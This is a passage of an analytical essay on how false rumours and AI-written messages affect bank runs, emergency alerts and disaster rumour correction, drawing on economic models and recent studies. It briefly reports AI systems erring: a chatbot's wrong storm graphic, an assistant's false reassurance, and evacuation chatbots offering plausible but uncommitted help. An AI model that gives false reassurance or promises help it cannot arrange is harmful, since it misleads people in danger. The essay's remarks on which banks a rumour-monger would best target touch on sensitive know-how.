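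Seger says that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and events resembling the Southport riots. The earlier exercise, which the newsletter Distillations/Constellations dates to 2018 in *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), did include a global health crisis. Its other five scenarios were an economic collapse, a state fake news campaign, a character assassination, xenophobic ethnic cleansing and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. With six scenarios this broad, a couple were likely to resemble later events, and many people had also predicted a pandemic.

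The choice of method also affects the answers. Distillations/Constellations raises the question of whether experts who started with a society that had already done everything right would find different interventions from experts who started with an attacker. Nobody seems to have tested this.

A bigger limitation for bank runs is that an arrow on a map shows that one thing affects another, but not how strongly. The economics of bank runs shows that whether a rumour ends in a few withdrawals or a collapse depends on how strong these effects are.

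### Why a sound bank can fail

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. A bank promises to repay its customers whenever they ask, but lends most of their money to borrowers who repay it over years. This works as long as only a few customers want their money at once.

Suppose a bank owes 100 customers £1,000 each, or £100,000 in total. It has £20,000 in cash, and loans that will bring in £85,000 if it waits for the borrowers to repay. That gives it £105,000, so it is solvent. But if it has to sell loans in a hurry, buyers will pay only 60 per cent of what they are worth.

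| Customers who withdraw | What is left for each customer who waits |
|---|---|
| 20 | £1,000 |
| 27 | £1,000 |
| 40 | £861 |
| 50 | £700 |
| 60 | £458 |
| 71 | Nothing |

If 50 customers withdraw, for instance, the bank pays the first 20 from its cash and must sell loans worth £50,000 to raise the other £30,000. That leaves loans worth £35,000 for the 50 customers who waited, or £700 each.

A customer who expects no more than 27 people to withdraw can safely leave her money in the bank, but if she expects 50, she should try to be one of them. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, so the same bank can carry on for years or fail this afternoon. Expecting others to run is enough to make customers run, even if they are calm and correctly informed about the bank's loans.

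Suppose a customer has £1,000 in a bank, would lose all of it if the bank failed, and values the trouble of withdrawing it at £5. Withdrawing is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5 per cent, so she has good reason to act on a rumour she thinks is almost certainly false. But her withdrawal makes a loss more likely for every other customer, whereas going indoors because of a doubtful missile alert does no harm to the neighbours. Acting first and checking afterwards is therefore good advice for a missile alert but terrible advice for a rumour about a bank.

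One of the two remedies Diamond and Dybvig examined is for the bank to stop paying out. If it stops after the 27th withdrawal, the remaining 73 customers will eventually get all their money, and those who understand this have no reason to hurry. In the meantime, though, they can't use that money for expenses such as rent. In the Demos scenario, several banks do restrict transfers, which could easily prompt customers of other banks to move their money while they can.

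The other remedy is deposit insurance, a guarantee that customers will be repaid if the bank fails. An insured customer risks perhaps a few days without access to her account. If she counts that inconvenience as a £50 loss, spending £5 to avoid it makes sense only when the chance of failure is above 10 per cent. The guarantee can prevent a run without any payout, provided that people believe it. A convincing fake of the Treasury suspending the guarantee would therefore probably be more dangerous than any fake about a single bank.

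### News that everyone has seen

If customers care mainly about what other customers will do, they should pay most attention to news that the others have seen too. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin put this into a formula in 2002. They considered people who want to be right about the facts and also want to match what everyone else does. In their model, the weight a person gives to a public report is

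α ÷ (α + (1 − r) × β)

where α is the precision of the public report, β the precision of the person's private information, and r the importance of matching others, from 0 to just under 1.

Suppose a customer's cousin works at the bank, and his information is four times as precise as a news story. If she cares only about the facts, r is 0 and the story gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If matching others accounts for 80 per cent of her concern, r is 0.8 and the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 4), or 56 per cent. She trusts the story no more in the second case, but gives it more weight because she can infer from it what thousands of other customers have just read, which she can't learn from her cousin.

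A public report comes close to creating common knowledge, as X's trending list did when it showed a false name for the Southport attacker. Messaging apps fall somewhere between public and private. WhatsApp's "Forwarded many times" label is a reason for caution, but readers can also infer from it that many other people may be looking at the same warning about their savings.

The model also implies that an accurate report can start a run. The imagined BBC bulletin begins "Queues are forming outside cash machines", and public news like that would send a sensible person with uninsured savings to a cash machine.

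### Why average nervousness is a poor guide

In Granovetter's model of riots, each person joins once the number of others taking part reaches that person's threshold. The model also works for bank customers. The table shows it applied to his two almost identical crowds and to a third in which everyone is equally nervous.

| 100 customers | Average threshold | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| One at each threshold from 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
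| The same, but the threshold of 1 becomes 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Everyone has a threshold of 1 | 1 | 0 |

No run happens at the bank in the last row, because each customer would withdraw only after seeing one other person do so, and nobody goes first. A pollster would still rank this bank as the one in most danger, since its customers are by far the most nervous.

One stubborn customer would hardly matter at a bank with millions of others, and the evenly spaced thresholds are artificial. In a better example for large groups, Granovetter supposed that thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent of the crowd. With a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points, about 6 per cent of people end up acting, but with 12.3, nearly everyone does. No survey could measure thresholds that precisely, so even a very good one might not be enough to predict whether a run will happen.

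A forged photograph of a queue outside a branch could make it look as if other customers are withdrawing, which a written rumour does less well. The forger doesn't have to persuade anyone that the bank is in trouble. In the last row of the table, one believable picture of one person withdrawing would be enough to make all 100 customers withdraw. The same picture wouldn't start a run at a bank where everyone waits for ten others to withdraw first.

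### Metro Bank and Silicon Valley Bank

Seger's main precedent is Metro Bank, a British bank. In 2019, false rumours spread on WhatsApp that it was in trouble, which seemed plausible because its share price had been falling. Some customers withdrew their money, although the bank was solvent. People wrote and forwarded the messages without generative AI.

Metro Bank survived. Deposit insurance at the time covered up to £85,000 per person at each British bank, so most ordinary savers had little to lose by waiting. The case shows that a false rumour with some basis in fact can get people to withdraw money, but not that it can make a sound bank fail.

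Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023. Its customers withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). That was about a quarter of its deposits. More than 90 per cent of the money in the bank was above the insured limit of $250,000 per customer, so most of it belonged to people who had a strong reason to withdraw it quickly.

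But the reports that frightened customers were largely true. The bank had just announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on a bond sale and was trying to raise new capital. The run started with these real losses, and customers' fear of what others would do then made it much worse, as Diamond and Dybvig's model would predict. The run is good evidence of how fast customers can now act together, but it is a poor guide to what a fake report can do.

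The bank with the false rumour survived and the bank that failed had real losses, so an attacker would do best to target a bank with some genuine weakness and many uninsured customers. In the Demos scenario, the thefts create that weakness. Deposit insurance would still protect most British households, and the scenario seems to depend on the apps failing to make them rush to withdraw money, because insurance protects a balance but doesn't guarantee immediate access to it.

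### What people say they would do

In early 2025 two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, tried to measure the possible effects of AI-written rumours about banks. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025), the firms used generative AI to produce false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe. They then showed this material to people in the UK and asked how they would respond.

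Of the 500 people polled, 33.6 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 per cent somewhat likely, Tech Monitor reported. Roughly 80 per cent said they were likely to share the material. The firms estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift as much as £1 million in deposits. They based the estimate on average deposits, advert prices and the number of people who would see the adverts.

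The £1 million figure is not a credible forecast because it relies on an implausibly high response to adverts. Tech Monitor reports a projection that 1,000 adverts could prompt at least 405 people to act. Poll respondents read what they are shown, but most people scroll past adverts. If one viewer in 1,000 acted instead of 405, the £1 million would shrink to about £2,500. That would still be a good return on a saboteur's £10, but it would hardly affect the bank.

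The answers are also only statements of intention. Moving a salary account takes more effort than answering "extremely likely", and the respondents had no queue, falling share price or nervous relatives to react to. "Moving" money can mean transferring it to another bank, which hurts one bank without taking deposits out of the banking system. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI harms, classifies the finding as a hazard because no run had taken place.

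Even accurate knowledge of customers' intentions would not be enough to predict the outcome. If 34 of the 100 customers in the earlier example withdrew their money, waiting would no longer be safe for the rest. If only a tenth of those 34 followed through, the bank would pay about three people from its cash. Whether the run then grew would depend on how many other customers would withdraw after seeing only three people do so, which the published results don't show.

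The working paper *Bank Run, Interrupted* tries to include this step. It uses a language model to simulate a representative population of depositors and shows them a viral post meant to cause panic. The resulting withdrawal rates go into a contagion model, in which withdrawals spread from one depositor to another through a network. This is closer to how a run works than a poll is. The author checked the simulated answers against human benchmarks, but simulated depositors have no savings to lose. Granovetter's bell curve suggests that a small error in how nervous the simulated depositors are could reverse the result.

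Banks seem moderately concerned. Revolut's head of financial crime told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible. The two firms recommended that banks connect their monitoring of social media and withdrawals, so that staff can see when a rumour starts to affect withdrawals. This is sensible even if the £1 million figure is wrong, and banks can do it without establishing whether AI wrote the rumour.

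### How much epistemic security is enough

The Demos exercise treats all this as a problem of epistemic security, an approach that goes back to *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* by Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020). They defined epistemic security as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. They were concerned with whether a democracy could still make decisions and act together in time.

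Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argued that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, because preparing for and responding to the crises it now faces requires more of it than before. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) A society could therefore fall below that level even if the quality of its news and public debate did not decline. She did not claim that the present state of information was especially dire, or that the threats to it would get much worse.

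Bank runs suggest how an accurate correction could fail by arriving too late. When customers had to stand in line at a branch, a run could take days, and a correction in the next morning's newspaper might arrive in time. It would be too late for a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank, where $42 billion left in a day. A run on every bank at once also requires a message that most of the country believes the same afternoon, whereas a branch manager can reassure a single queue in person.

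The argument is persuasive for fast crises but hard to test, because nobody can measure the threshold or how far a society is from it. According to SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, Seger distinguishes three components of epistemic security: whether people can get good information, how safe the information environment is, and how well people tell good information from bad. A country could improve on one and decline on another, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026), a follow-up from August, argues that Britain's information environment is becoming more vulnerable. If both claims are right, Britain's epistemic security is falling while the level it needs is rising.

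The experts in the 2025 exercise found seven areas for intervention that recurred in all four scenarios:

- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
- provenance of content and data, including digital signatures and watermarks
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- management of AI risks
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- preparedness of government and regulators

In the bank scenario, cybersecurity looks the most useful of these, because it could prevent the thefts that make the rumours believable and keep the apps running once people are worried. Provenance would help a customer reject a deepfake of her bank's chief executive but would not help with a genuine photograph of a queue. Media literacy could help too, but customers who have learned to suspect deepfakes may also dismiss a real video of the governor of the Bank of England, a form of the liar's dividend.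 CSER warns in its summary of the 2020 work that fixing one weakness can aggravate another.

Deposit insurance is not one of the seven areas, although it has the strongest theoretical case of any remedy and has long been used. The experts were looking for measures that would help in all four crises, and insurance does nothing about a chemical attack. Looking for common measures is a reasonable way to choose national priorities, but it can miss the best defence against a particular crisis. Insurance makes the rumour matter less to each customer, so fewer people have to judge correctly whether it is true.

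### Petrol, food and roads

A rush for petrol is like a bank run because a false report of a shortage can cause a real one. Suppose a town has 10,000 cars with 50-litre tanks, half full on average, and its filling stations normally sell 40,000 litres a day. If a false report persuades every driver to fill up at once, they will want 250,000 litres, more than six days' sales. The stations will run out even though nobody is driving more than usual. Each driver has good reason to hurry, because the last ones in the queue will get nothing.

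But drivers stop buying fuel once their 50-litre tanks are full. Demand then falls well below normal until they have used some of it, and deliveries can catch up. Storage space also limits food buying, although a household can stack a lot of rice in a spare room. Money takes up no space, so a depositor has no such reason to stop before the account is empty.

Governments also have fewer ways to reassure drivers and shoppers. A central bank can create as much money as a solvent bank needs to repay its customers, so people believe a guarantee that they will be repaid. A government can't create petrol this way, and it can keep a promise of more only if there are enough tankers to deliver it. The nearest equivalent is to limit how much each person can buy. Like a bank stopping withdrawals, this leaves something for people further back in the queue, but it also shows everyone that there is a problem.

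A queue at a filling station shows every passing driver that fuel is short. A queue outside a bank makes a run visible in the same way, but it also slows withdrawals and gives officials time to respond. With banking apps, customers can't see others withdrawing their money unless those people post about it, and there is no queue to slow the withdrawals.

People can die in traffic jams during an evacuation. Drivers who expect a jam have a reason to leave before it forms, much as depositors who expect a bank run have a reason to withdraw early, so a false report could send people from safe streets onto a road that others need. More withdrawals always make it more urgent to withdraw, but once a road is blocked, staying in a solid building may be safer than sitting in a car. Calming people can save a bank, but it won't stop a fire or flood, and it could leave people to die in their homes.

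A crowd's movement can endanger the people in it even when there is no other threat. In 2017, when Oxford Circus in London was full of Christmas shoppers, two men shouted at each other on an Underground platform there. According to Seger, false reports of gunfire then spread on Twitter and people stampeded. She calls it a panic, but research on the panic myth is a reason for caution about that word, since running from what sounds like gunfire is reasonable. As in a bank run, the harm came from the response to a danger that did not exist. A depositor who was wrong to wait can get her money back from the insurer, but nobody can offer a comparable guarantee to a shopper deciding whether to run. Reassurance would have to convince her that there was no gunman.

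## Official warnings written with AI

In early October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" might hit the Alabama coast. Sting jets are narrow streams of violent wind, best known from European winter storms. The manager had made the graphic with a chatbot, and its meteorology was wrong.

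In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, Bittle (2026) attributes the story to Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who heard it from a meteorologist. Myers said the manager wanted local people to focus on the risk in his county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". There is no sign that anyone was harmed. But a resident who checked the graphic's source would have found a real official, so following the usual advice for spotting a forgery would have made the graphic more believable.

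### Why officials turn to chatbots

The alerts that officials write without help set a low standard. Olson and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of the American phone alerts they studied contained all five parts of a complete warning. In *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, her testimony to Congress, Sutton (2025) attributes this partly to limited training and testing. Before a county can use the national alert system, one employee has to take a two-hour online course and one has to show that they can send a message. The monthly tests check the software, not the wording, so a message that reads "Test, Test, Test" is enough.

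Jargon also makes warnings hard to understand. In one study by Sutton's team, a significant share of people could not tell whether an "evacuation warning" or an "evacuation order" meant they should leave at once. States have also created more than 40 kinds of named alerts for missing people, such as the Purple Alert and Levi's Call, and these names mean little to visitors from other states.

Officials are also short of time. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, describes staff who must get a message out on a dozen platforms, from 90-character phone alerts to broadcasts and social media posts, each with its own limits. In Hawaii in 2018, staff needed 14 minutes to write and send one short correction. A language model can write a version for every platform in seconds. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies do not permit staff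 to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think that many staff already use it.

### A plainer alert with a new mistake

Snair and colleagues show the kind of alert they want to replace, from a simulated county in Missouri where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. It announces a "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT", locates the train by railway milepost and tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols". SIP stands for "shelter in place". A plainer version might read:

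> Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking ammonia, a gas that can burn your lungs and eyes. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, go indoors now. Shut windows and doors and turn off air conditioning. Do not drive away. We will tell you when it is safe to come out.

At about 300 characters, this fits the longer format for phone alerts, and most people could follow it. But the original defined the danger zone as two numbered sectors, "generally" north of the highway and west of the interstate. The plain version turns that rough description into an exact boundary, which is a dangerous error because a family just south of the highway, but inside one of the sectors, would think they were safe.

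The advice about windows and air conditioning is not in the original either, but it is standard for a gas leak and improves the message. A model that rewrites an alert can make both kinds of change in the same confident style. An official who reads only the new version cannot tell them apart without checking the map.

The largest check of AI-written warnings is fairly encouraging. *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write more than 100,000 messages about 13 kinds of emergency, from avalanches to armed attacks. The model worked from a list of events for each emergency, official safety advice and guidelines from warning research. Two crisis communication experts read 1,000 of the messages and found that five gave wrong advice and 38 needed small edits, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion".

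At that rate, about 30 of the 6,080 alerts in Olson and colleagues' study would have contained wrong advice, while more than 5,500 of the actual alerts were incomplete. Current models should do better. But the comparison favors the AI, because Gonella and colleagues gave the model the facts. The manager in Alabama seems to have also relied on a chatbot for the meteorology, which it got wrong.

The experts may also have been lenient about wording. Gonella and colleagues print, as a good example, a message from a landslide-prone part of Washington State that warns of "saturated ground conditions". Many residents would not connect that phrase with landslides. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing AI drafts with officials' own drafts for the same emergencies. The AI drafts would probably be more complete, given how incomplete officials' warnings tend to be, but this is a guess.

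### How much a good template can do

Sutton's team has an alternative method that needs no generative AI. The Warning Lexicon is a set of standard statements about what each hazard does and how people can protect themselves. Officials work through these statements step by step in software called the Message Design Dashboard. The team trained more than 500 emergency managers to use the software before the federal contract ended in May 2025, and those who completed the training knew more and wrote better afterwards.

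Sutton and colleagues found that readers understood and believed standardised messages built from this lexicon better than current ones. This is some of the best evidence that better-written alerts help readers, and it does not involve AI. A fair test of an AI drafting tool would therefore compare it with a good template as well as with an official writing from scratch. For a wildfire, a template may leave little to improve. An ammonia leak beside a crowded music festival is harder to prepare for, and a model that can adapt the standard statements might help there.

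People can understand a warning produced by either method and still not act on it. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, a field experiment, tested warnings during actual weather events. Some described only the weather, such as the wind speed, and others added its likely impacts. Adding the impacts did not change behaviour more, but people responded more when the event was closer. The experiment gives a reason not to assume that better comprehension saves lives, though it does not refute Sutton and colleagues, who tested whole messages and different outcomes.

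Software can also check a draft for missing parts. Sutton asked Congress to require alerting software to prompt officials for all five parts, because the software's makers had not built in the latest research themselves. Such prompts would help whether a person or an AI writes the draft, but they would not catch every problem. The ammonia alert includes something for nearly every part and is still close to unreadable.

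A language model could probably judge readability better than a list of required words. Simple rules can perform badly, as Fadurudeen found when he tried to detect false reassurance automatically by searching the assistant's answers for word patterns. The search missed 53 of the 57 cases he identified by reading. In the search results, telling the assistant to admit what it could not see also appeared to work, but his own reading showed no such benefit.

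### Translation

AI could most help people like the Spanish speakers of Saragosa, Texas, whom English-language tornado warnings did not reach. The US National Weather Service has used AI translation since late 2023, when the company Lilt began replacing slower manual translation. The translations covered Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. In April 2025 the Associated Press reported that the service had stopped translating because the contract had lapsed. Translation resumed later that month.

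The same report included rare evidence of how people responded to alerts. After the Kentucky tornadoes of 2021, a Spanish-speaking family told researchers that they had ignored a phone alert in English, then took shelter when it came in Spanish. This was before the Lilt contract, so it shows the value of translation but isn't evidence of how accurate the AI is. Few county offices have a Samoan speaker on the night shift, though, so their realistic alternative to machine translation is often no translation.

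Mistakes in AI-translated warnings are hard to catch when the official who approves the English text cannot read the other languages. Agencies can translate standard phrases in advance, have fluent speakers check them, and fill in only the place names and times during the emergency.

Counties that write alerts with the same AI model can all make the same mistake, in English as well as in translation. Suppose 40 counties each write their own alert, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious error. On average, two counties will get it wrong. If all 40 instead use the same model with the same instructions, and there is a 1 per cent chance of an error that affects every alert, the average falls to 0.4, but either every county is wrong or none is. If every county is wrong, a resident who checks a neighbouring county's alert will find the same mistake and take it for confirmation.

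### Different advice for different neighbours

Besides translating alerts, AI could tailor them to the recipient, telling a wheelchair user which shelter has a ramp or a family without a car where the bus stops. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) surveys research prototypes that write warnings from streams of sensor data, illustrate them, draw up escape plans and answer questions from official alert feeds. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested hurricane-preparedness chatbots with 441 Black, Hispanic and white residents of Florida. They varied the chatbots' formality and how far the chatbots adapted to the user's culture, and found that both made a difference. The study tested advice on preparing for a hurricane, when people have time for a conversation.

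There is less evidence on how to warn disabled people. Sutton told Congress that researchers do not yet know much about how best to reach people with access and functional needs, so there is little tested guidance to give a model that writes warnings for them.

Personalised advice can also make it harder for people to confirm a warning by watching what others do. Suppose two neighbours ask the county's AI assistant about a wildfire. It tells one to leave at once, because she drives slowly and has a horse to move, and tells the other that he has two hours. Both answers may be right, but when he sees her packing and she sees him watering the garden, both have a reason to doubt the advice.

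*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI ones. When the two agreed, trust and the intention to take protective action both rose. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people respond the same way when a neighbour receives a more severe warning than they do, those with two hours to spare will leave early and fill the road before they need to use it.

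An agency could reduce this risk by telling everyone on a street the same hazard, boundary and deadline, and tailoring only the advice on how to meet the deadline. The woman with the horse would then hear that everyone must be out by six and that she should start loading the horse now.

### What happens when people learn that AI was involved

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, examines the hard choice public agencies face over whether to disclose their use of AI. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 American adults four real health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, none had been made with AI. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited the post, while others saw a denial or no label. A last group were told only at the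 end that the CDC had supposedly been hiding its use of AI.

The up-front label lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, where the average was 6.12. People also learned less from labelled posts. Long and colleagues put this loss at 17 per cent, but the figure seems to be the fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants answered 6.3 questions out of 8 correctly on average, and from there a 17 per cent fall in the odds means about a quarter of a question fewer. Concealing the use of AI did more damage, as people who found out late rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had known from the start.

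Earlier studies mostly found that disclosing AI use lowers trust somewhat. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure consistently lowered trust. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* describes a test involving a fictional chocolate company whose product had made customers ill. Readers preferred the release they thought a person had written.

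Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports that disclosing the use of AI raised trust in surveys in the United States and Britain, especially when the message stressed that a person had overseen the AI. Long and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because their labels did not mention human oversight. Softening "generated" to "edited" made no difference in their study. A sentence about human review might work better, but in a 90-character alert it would take the space needed for the name of the shelter.

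People may also trust a message less without being less influenced by it. In the study behind PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues labelled arguments about policies such as drug imports, and the labels did not significantly reduce how persuasive the arguments were. None of these experiments involved an approaching fire. People who trust an alert slightly less might still go indoors, or they might look for a second source first.

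AI-made pictures may be riskier than AI-written text. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* found that participants trusted a message's source less when a label identified its image as AI-made, and that trust fell by about as much when they only suspected it. Leaving the label off a graphic like the one in Alabama therefore doesn't help an agency keep the trust of viewers who suspect the image is AI-made.

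It is still unclear whether the public would forgive an AI's error as readily as a person's. *To Run or Not to Run* sets out an experiment in which 420 people read a hurricane alert from an AI or a human source, sometimes with the wrong shelter address. The paper predicts that the mistake will reduce trust more when it comes from the AI.

### Talking reluctant residents into leaving

Some people stay even after reading a good warning. Fire services phone them or knock on their doors, but never have enough staff. Ten operators making six calls an hour each would need more than 33 hours to phone 2,000 households, while an AI could phone them all at once.

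In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade residents to evacuate. Volunteers played residents of a town with a wildfire approaching and typed messages to three AI operators. The first was a plain language model, the second could also draw on examples from earlier conversations, and the third, also called DiPS, chose a persuasion style at each turn based on what the resident had just written. Each operator had 54 conversations. The plain model got 42 residents to agree to leave, the one with examples got 35, and DiPS got 44.

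Zhang and colleagues present DiPS as the most successful, but its lead over the plain model is only two conversations. DiPS did worst in a first round with simulated residents. It came first, with 92 per cent, after they used what they had learned from the volunteers to make the simulated residents more realistic. That second result is weaker support than a fresh test with people would have been. The comparison with human operators in earlier versions of the same exercise is more useful.

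| Resident | Agreed to leave, human operator | Agreed to leave, AI operators |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, busy working from home | 20 of 26 | 7 of 9 |
| Lindsay, babysitting two children | 12 of 12 | 37 of 45 |
| Niki, at home with her husband | 9 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Ross, stranded in a van with elderly passengers | 27 of 29 | 9 of 18 |

The AI did as well as people with Bob, who mainly needed convincing. Ross was already willing to go but needed another vehicle, and the AI operators often gave him plausible replies without committing to anything he could use. They also did much worse when volunteers made unexpected demands. The comparison is loose, because the human operators had talked to experimenters who answered with recorded lines, and some of the numbers are tiny. But the pattern makes sense, since a model can't send a vehicle on its own.

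If one in ten of those 2,000 households needs a lift, an AI that reaches everyone in five minutes will produce 200 requests for transport almost at once. If the AI promises Ross a ride without a dispatcher knowing, Ross might stop looking for other help, which could be deadly. An AI operator should book the vehicle through the dispatch system or pass the call to someone who can.

The volunteers also had no house to lose and no relatives to wait for, so agreeing to leave was easy. Nobody has yet shown that such a system gets more people out of a burning town.

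### Who signs, and how long it takes

Cheng's team proposes that a human expert review every AI-generated message for accuracy, ethics and empathy. The ammonia alert and the Isaias graphic show why the accuracy check is needed. A forecaster who glanced at the graphic before it went out would have caught the mistake.

Review takes time, though, and the delay can also endanger people. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI draft in 200 contains dangerous advice, the rate in CrisiText, and that such a draft would put 100 people in serious danger. Sending drafts unchecked would then endanger an average of one person for every two alerts. A check that catches every error is worthwhile if the delay endangers fewer people than that.

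| Situation | People endangered by each minute of delay | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Flash flood already in the valley | 1 | 30 seconds |
| Wildfire an hour away | 0.1 | 5 minutes |
| Hurricane expected tomorrow | 0.001 | More than 8 hours |

If the error rate is ten times higher, which is quite possible when officials give the model incomplete reports from a chaotic scene, all these times are ten times longer. They are shorter if the reviewer misses errors. It is hard for a reviewer to stay alert when only one draft in 200 is bad. It would probably help if the reviewer checked the place, the time and the instruction one by one against the original report, instead of judging whether the message looks all right.

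For flash floods, it is better for people to approve the wording of warnings months in advance. The American earthquake warning system already sends a fixed message to drop, cover and hold on, because nobody could review a new one in the few seconds available. For slower hazards, human review need not make warnings later than they are now. If an official takes ten minutes to write an alert, an AI draft that appears in seconds and takes five minutes to check saves nearly half that time.

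American rules also don't make clear who is accountable for a warning written with AI. According to Sutton, the Federal Communications Commission regulates the broadcasters and phone companies that carry alerts but not the authorities that write them. The national alert system does not require those authorities to have a written policy on using the system or on using AI. An official can blame the software for a bad warning, the software's maker can blame the official who sent it, and the company behind the model may not know that a county was using it.

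Banning chatbots may be the worst arrangement for an agency whose staff use them anyway. Staff then have a reason to hide their use, so no colleague checks the output, and the public finds out only after something has gone wrong. In Long and colleagues' experiment, the agency lost the most trust when people discovered the AI use late. An agency that allowed AI drafts, named the person who must approve each one and kept a record of the changes would at least know which of its warnings might contain AI errors.

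## Correcting rumours with AI while an emergency unfolds

Agencies that use AI to write warnings could also use it to answer false reports, such as those that often circulate about American disaster relief. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024, one of the most widespread falsehoods was that FEMA would give victims only $750. The Carnegie Endowment attributes much of its spread to Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The $750 payment was real, but it was for emergency supplies, and FEMA also offered up to $42,500 to repair or rebuild a home. A family that believed the rumour could reasonably have decided that applying wasn't worth the trouble. A correction would have done them little good unless it also told them about the other money.

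Rumours also harmed people who didn't believe them. Atmos' *The Hurricane Conspiracies Made It Clear—We're Going Climate Delulu* describes a survivor whose limited internet connection brought viral rumours instead of information from local aid groups. As Hurricane Milton approached Florida two weeks after Helene, a prank call sent a large number of police to a house owned by FEMA's head, Deanne Criswell. FEMA records described by Carrier Management (2025) also show that staff received death threats and lost working time to misinformation.

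FEMA faced so many rumours that it set up a page to debunk them, according to Scientific American's *Why Disasters Like Hurricanes Milton and Helene Unleash So Much Misinformation*. Such a page gives reporters, charities and relatives one place to check. But it reaches only people who look for it, and in this case they also had to trust the agency accused in the rumours.

Two years after Helene, opinions differ on whether officials are coping with rumours. Andrew Long (2026), in *After the Flood Came the Lies*, reports that officials who dealt with the storm say they are better prepared now. Bittle (2026), in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, writes that rumours spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, and blames staff cuts, weaker moderation by social media companies and generative AI. Both could be right if officials have improved but the volume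 of rumours has grown faster than their ability to respond.

### The blackout that was due on 17 November

In September 2026 FEMA announced a routine test of the Emergency Alert System, which would interrupt television and radio for about a minute on 17 November. In the week before the test, Microsoft's services failed for parts of three days, and a fault grounded every flight in the country. People online took these events as signs that a 90-day national blackout would begin on the day of the test. Most of their evidence was real, and like many people who pass on rumours, they were trying to solve a problem together.

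Other accounts promoted cryptocurrency. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, quotes one called Whale News Daily, which warned that bank balances would fall to zero and urged people to hold cryptocurrency offline. On 14 November, a TikTok account that also promoted cryptocurrency posted a video of President Trump apparently announcing the blackout. The video was altered footage from 9 November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a PolitiFact investigation. The same day, an X user shared a fake post in Trump's name that told Americans to store 90 days of food and withdraw their cash. Lead Stories found no such post on his account. The 90-day figure may have sounded familiar because news reports in October had said the Pentagon might require its bases to manage alone for that long.

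AI probably played some part, but nobody has established how much. Briceño (2026), in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17*, calls the Trump video "manipulated", which could mean AI or ordinary editing. PBS News republished her fact check as *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026), with the tag "artificial intelligence". The tag is plausible, because changing what a president says in a video is now a typical use of generative AI. The written post required only a text editor. The outages and the test were enough to start the rumour without the video or the post.

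*FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today’s Emergency Alert Test* (James, 2026), one of the corrections, also shows a trace of AI. Its links to official documents carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, so somebody at Newsweek probably used ChatGPT to find them.

FEMA said on 16 November that there was "no secret emergency". Several major banks had outages that same day, and Apple's services failed on the day of the test, according to Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026). Officials said these were separate technical faults, but someone who had just read that the banks would shut down, and then couldn't log in, might have taken the outage as confirmation.

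One Facebook video about the supposed blackout had more than 57,000 likes, but none of these reports describes empty shelves or a run on a bank. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, told States Newsroom, whose report Raw Story republished, that the average theory "dies on the vine". He cautioned against treating viral posts as evidence of what the public believes.

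The Homeland Security secretary said that Americans did not need to stockpile. He was right about the blackout, but people could have taken his statement as advice against keeping even a few days' supplies. In October, the British government had begun asking households to keep enough for three days. A better correction would have said that no blackout was expected but that keeping three days of food and water is still a good idea.

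### Finding the rumours that matter

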